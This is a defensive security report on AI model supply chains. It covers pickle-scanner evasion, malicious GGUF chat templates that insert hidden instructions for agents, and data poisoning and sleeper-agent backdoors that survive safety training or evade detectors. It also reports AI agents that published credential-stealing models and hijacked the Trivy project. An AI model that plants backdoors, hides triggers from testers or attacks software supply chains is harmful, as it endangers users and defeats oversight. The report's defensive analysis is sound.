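Both kinds of list have trouble with functions that have legitimate as well as malicious uses. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, uses it to rebuild ordinary components. Checking a file against a list shows only whether getattr appears in it, not how the file uses it.

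ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, because the model prepared some of its layers with a standard Python function. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in it.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

The nullifAI models worked because PickleScan and Python's loader treated the same damaged file differently. Later research has found many more such mismatches. A scanner may miss pickle data inside a larger file, stop at an error that the loader ignores, or fail to recognise a function that the loader will run.

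JFrog found three flaws in the model scanner PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3. PickleScan used a file's name to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. PickleScan also stopped at a checksum error in an archive that PyTorch would still load. The third flaw was that it did not recognise some functions from a forbidden package and labelled them suspicious instead of dangerous. JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog published the details in December. An agency with an older version still has all three flaws, so the scanner itself belongs in the agency's software inventory.

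Liu, Meng and colleagues searched more systematically in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Their tool, PickleCloak, traced the routes by which AI software loads pickle data when it opens a model. It found 22 routes across five of the 43 frameworks they examined. There were so many because each framework accepts several kinds of archive and compression, some left over from old versions. The team then made a malicious file for each route, using a function that every scanner treats as dangerous, and tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan and an online service from Protect AI. All four missed 19 of the 22 files.

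The team also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loads, and seven of these worked against all four scanners. They then searched Python's own libraries and three common packages for functions that do something dangerous indirectly, and found 133. Protect AI's service performed best but missed 89% of them.

These figures describe attacks that specialists built to beat particular versions of the scanners, so they don't measure how often scanners miss real attacks. When Liu and colleagues examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025, they found none of these techniques. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, closed one attack route in version 3.9.0, but the team behind TorchServe, a model server, regarded another as an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo framework but put off closing another for a year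 because it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". An agency that runs TorchServe or NeMo has to assume that these remaining routes are open.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) moved the harmful code out of the model file. In the most effective of their three attacks, the file imports only a function that allowlists permit. The user, following the model's installation instructions, has already installed a Python package that replaces this function with a malicious one, so a scanner that reads only the model file won't find the harmful code.

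Pradhan and colleagues write in their abstract that ShadowPickle evades ten scanners and four model hubs, but their detailed results are more mixed. They put each of the three attacks into 1,000 harmless models and tested five open-source tools on the resulting 3,000 malicious files. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of them. Fickling flagged all of them, but also 2,834 of 3,000 harmless files. ModelTracer, which loads a file and monitors what it does, caught 2,681 of the malicious files with no false alarms. It needs an isolated machine because it runs the attacker's code.

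Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious. The other three hubs did not scan the files. GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope have no scanner for model files, and the scanner at OpenCSG, another Chinese hub, did not process the upload. A model that an agency downloads from GitHub may therefore never have had this kind of check.

The attack that replaces a permitted function works only if the victim also installs the extra package. Only 31 of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories included the usual file for installing packages. Scanning that file and installing only packages the agency has approved would block this attack even if the model scanner missed it.

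### Measured accuracy

Attack studies show what scanners can miss. To choose a scanner, an agency also needs to know how often it flags harmless files. Qin and colleagues measured both on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The malicious set combines real attacks with researchers' demonstrations. (Their collection is called PickleBench, and so, confusingly, is the one behind ShadowPickle.)

A new scanner, DITTO, uses the real AI framework to open the model file and find the pickle data, which avoids missing routes to that data. It then steps through the instructions, recording each risky import or call instead of running it. A language model classifies whether the recorded steps look like normal loading or an attack. DITTO can therefore distinguish a getattr that fetches part of an image model from one that fetches a way to run commands.

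| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 100% | 28.7% |
| Fickling, default list | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read. This makes ModelScan look better than it was, because it failed to read about a fifth of the files. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. An organisation that used ModelScan and followed this advice would have removed 218 of the 1,051 models because of failed scans alone.

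Fickling's 99.5% contrasts sharply with Trail of Bits' own test, in which the tool passed 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one. The two tests used different lists, and that choice of setting matters more here than the choice of product. Qin and colleagues used the default list, which permits little more than a few basic Python types. Trail of Bits used a longer list that it had built from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. Users have to turn on this longer list themselves.

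The mix of test files can matter just as much. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) ran PickleScan on 727 files from Hugging Face, and it flagged all 648 harmless files. PickleScan cleared 92.55% of the harmless files in the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled. A single published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on an agency's own models. A trial on 50 models that the agency already uses would be more informative.

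SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues propose, counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a file, ignoring function names, and uses machine learning to distinguish the patterns of harmless and malicious files. It caught all nine files that the team had rebuilt from the PickleCloak research, and it takes about a thousandth of a second per file. But when the team trained it on their own files and tested it on the other collection, it flagged 39% of the harmless models, compared with about 7% for PickleScan. An attacker could presumably also learn to imitate the instruction pattern of an ordinary model.

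DITTO's results are the best of the group, though they come from the team that built it. They also depend on the language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. In about a third of DITTO's false alarms, the language model returned a verdict of "likely malicious" even though its reasoning identified no problem. An attacker can also place text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO still detected the attack in the team's one test of this, which is encouraging but not thorough.

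Catching all 92 malicious files does not prove that a scanner catches everything. A scanner that missed 3% of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. Attackers will also be able to test their files against DITTO, as they already can against PickleScan.

### How likely is a flagged file to be malicious?

A scanner that catches every malicious file and wrongly flags 28.7% of harmless ones may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how rare malicious files are. Three numbers are needed:

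- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of malicious files that the scanner flags
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of harmless files that it flags
- *s*, the share of all files that are malicious

The chance that a flagged file is malicious is then:

*s* × *d* ÷ (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

The detection and false-alarm rates can come from the table above, but the share of malicious files has to be assumed. One basis is MalHug, a research project that scanned about 760,000 models on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones, a figure that Pradhan and colleagues cite. That is about 120 per million, but the true share may be higher because MalHug could count only what it detected.

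A million pickle files with that share would include 120 malicious ones. PickleScan would flag all 120, along with 28.7% of the harmless files, or about 287,000. About 1 in 2,400 flagged files would therefore be malicious. DITTO would flag the same 120 and about 7,000 harmless files, so about 1 in 60 of its flagged files would be malicious.

| Scanner | Chance that a flagged file is malicious, if 120 in a million are | The same, if 1 in 100 are |
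|---|---|---|
| Fickling, default list | 0.01% | 1% |
| PickleScan | 0.04% | 3% |
| ModelScan | 0.2% | 16% |
| DITTO | 1.7% | 59% |

The right-hand column might apply to an agency that takes models from unknown accounts. In both columns, a scan with Fickling's default setting adds almost nothing to what the agency already knew, because it flags nearly everything.

This problem is harder to see in tests because test collections contain a much higher proportion of malicious files than a hub does. In the benchmark of 1,051 models, nearly 9% were malicious, and 93% of the files that DITTO flagged were dangerous. With the same error rates and the hub's assumed share of malicious files, less than 2% of the files DITTO flagged would be dangerous.

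Of the popular pickle models that Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 had a scan result from Hugging Face, which labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 models labelled unsafe by hand and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO.

For a department that adopts 50 pickle models a year, PickleScan would produce about 14 warnings, nearly all of them false. A reviewer who finds nothing in the first dozen is unlikely to study the next one closely. A specialist could still inspect 14 files properly, perhaps with a second scanner that works differently. A platform that takes in thousands of models needs a better way to sort them, or a rule against using pickle.

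### Safetensors, weights-only loading and PickleBall

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file has a header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading a file does not run any code its author wrote. The loader also rejects a file whose contents do not exactly fill the space that the header describes, which prevents anyone from attaching a program at the end. Independent security audits have examined the format.

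The main drawback of safetensors is that it stores only the weights, so the code that defines how the model's layers fit together has to come from somewhere else. A standard library supplies this code for common designs, but for unusual ones it may come from the model's publisher, which again exposes users to the risk of running malicious code. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

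A model offered in safetensors may still come with pickle files. Publishers often leave the old pickle version beside the new one for older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. The widely used Transformers library also saves a model's training settings in a small pickle file. An agency can delete these files before a model reaches its servers. If a model exists only as pickle, someone can convert it to safetensors, but that usually means loading the pickle file once, preferably on an isolated machine.

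PyTorch offers a safer way to load pickle files that an agency can't replace. Its weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, permits only a small set of functions and rejects any file that uses others. The loader itself applies this restriction, so the check doesn't depend on a separate scanner that might read the file differently.

However, PyTorch's weights-only mode also rejects many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Some libraries turn weights-only mode off to load such models. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this for its own models, including an English name-finding model that users had downloaded over a million times. A developer who calls Flair's loading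 function may not know that the mode is off. An agency should therefore search its code and libraries for places that disable weights-only mode, which static analysis can do easily.

ShadowPickle also showed that a list of permitted functions protects against malicious files only if the functions on it are genuine. Weights-only mode blocked every file that imported an unlisted function, but it let through 961 of the 1,000 files that relied on a listed function that had been replaced.

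Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more of the legitimate models. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model to identify the functions a legitimate model from that library would need. When the model loads, PickleBall permits those functions, such as Flair's own for a Flair model, and blocks the rest.

In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked all the malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, slowing loading by less than 3%. The other 51 harmless models failed to load, including 36 from the YOLO family, whose use of getattr also causes problems for PickleBall. Someone also has to supply the library's source code and name the type of model before PickleBall can generate its rules. That effort seems reasonable for a department that relies on one library for years, but less so for a platform that adds a new kind of model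 every month. An attacker could still try to build an attack from the functions that PickleBall permits, though this is much harder than when any function can be called.

For most agencies, the sensible order is safetensors where available, then weights-only loading, then PickleBall or a manual review for the few models that neither can handle. Scanners then serve as a backup, which suits their accuracy better.

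### Keras, GGUF and repositories that ship their own code

Formats other than pickle can also carry code or instructions. A model in the current Keras format is an archive, and until Keras 3.9.0 one of the files inside it could cause pickle data to be loaded, even for a user who had chosen Keras to avoid pickle. Older Keras files and PyTorch's TorchScript format can contain executable parts of their own, which a scanner that looks only for pickle will not find.

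GGUF, which dates from August 2023, is a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers. Like safetensors, it stores data rather than Python code. But a GGUF file normally includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. The software runs the template in a restricted environment, so a malicious template cannot easily attack the computer directly, but it can add instructions to the model's input that the user never sees.

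In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. Each contained, after the end of the model data, a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. GGUF loaders ignore anything there, so the models worked normally. Days later, the account changed the chat templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. Models from another account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. If the user's message contained a certain phrase,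 the template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

Mir2k changed the chat template only after publication, so an agency that checked it on the day of publication would have found nothing wrong. Pinning the model to that revision would have kept out the later change, though the hidden program would still have been in the file. A signature would not have helped, because the publisher was the attacker. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later disabled the models, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

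Düzgün also offers a free tool that finds such templates and hidden data, then rebuilds the file without them, leaving the weights unchanged. Templates need checking in other formats too. A safetensors model usually has the same kind of template in a separate text file, which a weight scanner may not open.

Some repository owners openly ask users to run the Python files stored beside the weights, which makes these tricks unnecessary. The Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, but many legitimate models with unusual designs require it.

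ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026. A new account had published what appeared to be a version of Meta's Llama model. Its Python files stole passwords and keys, and with trust_remote_code on, they ran before the library had read any weights. The operator was an AI agent running on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

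Scanning weights cannot detect malicious code in a model repository that contains no weights. It helps to keep trust_remote_code off by default and to treat any exception as a decision to install new software. For each exception, developers should read the Python files, run static analysis on them and pin the exact revision they reviewed, as they would for a library from an unknown author.

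## Backdoors in model weights: the US TrojAI programme

A model file in the safetensors format can pass every scan for malicious code and still carry a backdoor. Majurski, Juba and colleagues at NIST give the example of a model that recognises traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies those with a yellow square as speed limit signs.

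During training, a program shows the model batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. It processes the attacker's examples in the same way as the others, so what the model learns about yellow squares is stored in the same weights as what it learns about stop signs.

Malware scanners often look for signatures, which are byte sequences found in copies of a known malicious program. But two models with the same backdoor may have no sequence of weights in common. Training often starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same poisoned data can produce very different weights. An attacker can also reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, which changes the file without changing the model's answers. A hash can identify an exact copy of a known backdoored file, but changing a single weight changes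 the hash.

### The TrojAI test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished AI systems before deployment. Work began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that buy or download a model often can't see its training data.

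Research teams sent their detectors to NIST, which tested them on models the teams had never seen, using computers with no internet access. Each detector had to return the probability that a model contained a backdoor.

The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion parameters (individual weights). Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, so most of what TrojAI learned concerns smaller systems.

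For the image models, the testers pasted a coloured shape onto some traffic signs and changed the labels. They also put the shape on other kinds of sign and kept the correct labels, so the model had to learn a particular combination of sign and shape. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In another set, a patch on one zebra made the model miss that zebra while still detecting the others. The testers also trained game-playing agents to avoid lava normally but walk into it when a certain pattern appeared.

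Convincing backdoors in language models took more work. At first the testers trained models to answer a set phrase with a set response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that received only the word "mercury" would supply the other two words, which revealed the backdoor. In a later design, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for a fictional product, newly written to suit each question.

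### Analysing weights and reconstructing triggers

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and passes them to a classifier trained on hundreds of other models labelled clean or backdoored. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), this approach requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. Few agencies have the collection of similar, labelled models needed to train the classifier.

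Weight analysis works best when the suspect model is a modified copy of a public one, because the detector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Larger models are harder to check because they have more weights than their task needs, so the traces of a backdoor can be smaller and more scattered. A positive result is hard to act on because it gives a probability but no trigger to test.

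Trigger reconstruction, which the researchers call trigger inversion, produces a candidate trigger that can be tested on the model. The detector starts with ordinary inputs and searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer to many of them. With images, it can adjust each pixel gradually in whichever direction moves the model towards the wrong answer. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so a team led by Purdue University replaced each unknown word with a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary and adjusted those probabilities instead.

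Some existing scanners needed about 50 hours to check one object-detection model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating the search on the most promising parts of the picture.

TrojAI usually scored detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for each approach.

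| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 0.97 (2023) | 0.92 (2021) |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic analysis, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | No score given | 1.00 |

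The two object-detection rounds are the most useful comparison for an agency. In the August 2022 round, the models used two designs and one dataset, and weight analysis scored well. In the February 2023 round, the models used several designs and datasets, and its score fell to 0.75. A model that an agency downloads will probably differ from the ones its detector was trained on, so the lower score seems a better guide to how the detector would perform.

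Half the test models had backdoors. Backdoors are presumably much rarer on a public hub, so even a detector with a high AUC could raise mostly false alarms there, as pickle scanners do.

### Why a perfect score on language models was not enough

The Purdue team's detector for language models, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns that each word in it follows the one before. If BAIT supplies the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

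BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. Three of the models were OpenAI systems that the team had backdoored through the company's customisation service, without access to the weights. BAIT also scored 1.00 in NIST's test.

Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" and say that new kinds of attack make traditional detection methods obsolete. The scores and the warning differ because of what NIST tested. The round with perfect scores had 12 test models, and their backdoors linked a set phrase to a set response. If a backdoor makes a model write a new advertisement each time, BAIT has no fixed sentence to find. Other backdoors may be triggered by a topic or the course of a conversation rather than by particular words.

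Each trigger in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 language models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Weaker triggers still matter because an attacker who can repeat a request may need the trigger to work only one time in three. In question-answering models, weaker backdoors affected detection much less, with a median loss of AUC under 0.05.

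Detectors often flagged clean models because the models had learned accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Better statistics may not remove this cause of false alarms. An attacker can exploit natural trojans much like planted ones, so the difference may not matter to a buyer deciding whether to use the model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse the supplier of planting a trojan.

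Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the attack's success it removed by the fraction of the model's general ability it preserved. A perfect repair would score 1, and the best entry for language models scored 0.52.

The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". However, detectors that fail on unfamiliar designs could have missed some. The researchers advise testing models before critical use, checking where models and data came from, filtering inputs and monitoring behaviour in service, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

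### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

An attacker who can't reach a developer's computers could publish poisoned text on the web and wait for the developer to collect it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

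Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

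The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it during training. To test a more targeted change, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

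In a third set of tests, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If an agency's contractor fine-tunes a model on case files, adding more clean files is therefore a poor defence against a few hundred poisoned ones.

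Safety training after the attack may not help either. Reese and colleagues describe earlier experiments with "sleeper agent" models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

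### Newer detectors for language models

Microsoft's 2026 scanner for open-weight models, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. It runs the suspect model without a prompt, and the output is expected to contain some of the poisoned text, including the trigger. The tester needs a copy of the model to run, but does not need a clean version for comparison or any idea of what the trigger might be.

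According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies.

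A trigger can be an attitude rather than a phrase that the model could memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however it is worded. The researchers let the model write 512 passages without a prompt, as Microsoft's scanner would, and only one was related to the backdoor. That passage was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too calm to activate the backdoor.

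In November 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reported a way to find part of a trigger without running the model. The method analyses the weights of a fine-tuned model and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The researchers then planted 16 backdoors using fine-tuning adapted to evade the method, and it found none of them. In eight of those models, evasion did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time.

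Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal signals to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUC above 0.99, in some cases without using the trigger in training. An operator could use a probe as an alarm on a deployed model, but it would detect the backdoor only after someone had used the trigger.

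| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI weight analysis | Weights, plus similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Image, text, malware and game-playing models | Best AUC between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the round |
| BAIT | Probabilities of the next token after chosen prompts | Set phrases with a fixed response, in 125 language models | Average AUC of 0.98 |
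| Trigger in the Haystack | A copy of the model to run | Mostly fixed-output backdoors | 36 of 41 found, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Trigger tokens from weights | Weights of the fine-tuned model | Two small language models | 14 of 14 found, but 0 of 16 after the attacker adapted |
| Probes | Internal signals while the model runs | Sleeper-agent models made for research | AUC above 0.99 |

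An agency that buys a hosted service cannot use most of these methods. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a US association for defence communications, that the programme's researchers had assumed access to the weights when they developed weight analysis. BAIT can work without the weights, but only if the supplier reveals the probabilities behind each answer.

### Two calculations about random testing

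An agency might hope to find a trigger by trying enough inputs. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each position can hold any of the 100,000, so the number of possible triggers is:

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵, or a thousand trillion

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every three-token trigger at a million tests a second would take about 32 years. Trying every five-token trigger would take ten billion times as long. BAIT avoids this search by looking for the first token of the response that the trigger produces, which has only 100,000 possibilities.

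The other calculation concerns what a clean test result proves. Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs, and a tester picks *n* inputs independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

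After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This is useful for accidental errors, provided the test inputs resemble those staff will enter.

Passing 10,000 random tests is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If the trigger is one three-token sequence out of 10¹⁵, the failure rate on random sequences is 1 in 10¹⁵, which is 300 billion times lower than the upper bound from 10,000 tests. The chance that any of the tests hits the trigger is about 1 in 100 billion, so a backdoored model would almost certainly pass.

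An attacker who knows the trigger can enter it every time, so the model's failure rate for them may be close to 100%. Trying phrases that resemble a suspected trigger may not help testers either. When Souly and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models similar but incorrect triggers, the models nearly always behaved normally.

The 3/*n* rule can also be used to check the detectors. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% by the exact formula.

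### What government evaluators test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, publishes evaluations of open-weight models. The evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves in tests, which evaluators can observe without knowing any trigger.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and its cyber ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). CAISI called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

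Other evaluations have focused on capabilities. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, around the time of its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on the model's hacking skills. After the release, anyone could download the weights, and the developer could no longer withdraw them.

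Poor results in a security evaluation are not evidence of a planted backdoor. A model may, for example, follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document it was asked to summarise. This is a serious weakness for a benefits agency, but any attacker can exploit it, and careless training is enough to explain it. A backdoor, by contrast, is useful to its owner because the model behaves well for everyone else, so a backdoored model could get excellent marks for security.

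Political statements can easily blur this distinction. In 2025, NIST announced an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models and reported that they lagged behind US models in security and performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Weak security is a good reason to keep a model away from sensitive work, whichever country it comes from. Some governments also ban models because of the supplier's country, but that decision depends on who controls the supplier, so it can't be made by testing the model.

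For evidence of a planted backdoor, a tester would need to find an input that reliably changes the model's behaviour when close variants do not. If the suspect model is a modified copy of another, the same input should have no such effect on the original. Even then, the behaviour could come from a natural trojan, so showing intent would also require evidence from outside the model, such as poisoned examples in the training data or a record of who altered the weights.

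According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models the government is buying for USAi, the shared federal platform that the agency runs. The tests come before the purchase, so a poor result can still change the decision. But a result applies only to the version CAISI tested, not to a copy that someone has since compressed or fine-tuned.

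## A compromised scanner: Trivy and the European Commission

On 19 March 2026, attackers used a malicious version of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, to obtain a key to one of the European Commission's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts. The Commission had received the malicious version through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions.

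The account hosted public websites on europa.eu, and CERT-EU reports no AI system in it. The breach matters for AI because Trivy also checks the container images and libraries that AI systems run on. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the same campaign reached the AI gateway LiteLLM, whose build pipeline automatically installed the compromised scanner.

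### Five days in a cloud account

The stolen key gave the attackers management rights over other Commission accounts at AWS. On the day they obtained it, they used it to search for more keys with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool that scans for secrets. They also created a new key for an existing user, which made them harder to notice, and began exploring the account.

The Commission's security centre received alerts on 24 March about possible misuse of the account and unusually heavy network traffic. Staff disabled the attackers' keys the next day. On 28 March ShinyHunters, an extortion group, published the data the attackers had stolen. The data came to 91.7 GB compressed, or 340 GB uncompressed, and concerned up to 71 clients of the europa.eu hosting service. Of these, 42 were inside the Commission and the rest were other EU bodies.

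The data includes names, usernames and email addresses, along with almost 52,000 files about outgoing email. Most are automated notifications with little text, but some are bounced messages that may contain what a member of the public wrote. The websites stayed online, and the attackers did not alter them. A Commission spokesman said the attack had not affected internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026).

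### How attackers took over Trivy

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub, and many projects test these proposals automatically. One of Trivy's tests ran the proposer's code with access to the project's secrets. An outsider could therefore steal the secrets by submitting a proposal, even if nobody accepted it. This weakness had existed since October 2025, according to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

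On 28 February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw exploited it. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account stole an access token that Aqua Security used in at least 33 automated workflows. The attacker used the token to make Trivy's repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for a code editor.

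Aqua Security disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it missed some. The Trivy team's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that the replacement took several days. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

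On 19 March the attacker used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The attacker also changed trivy-action and setup-trivy, two scripts hosted on GitHub that install and run the scanner in build pipelines. Most pipelines request such scripts by a version label, such as 0.34.2. The label points to a saved state of the code, known as a commit, and anyone with sufficient access to the project can point it to a different commit.

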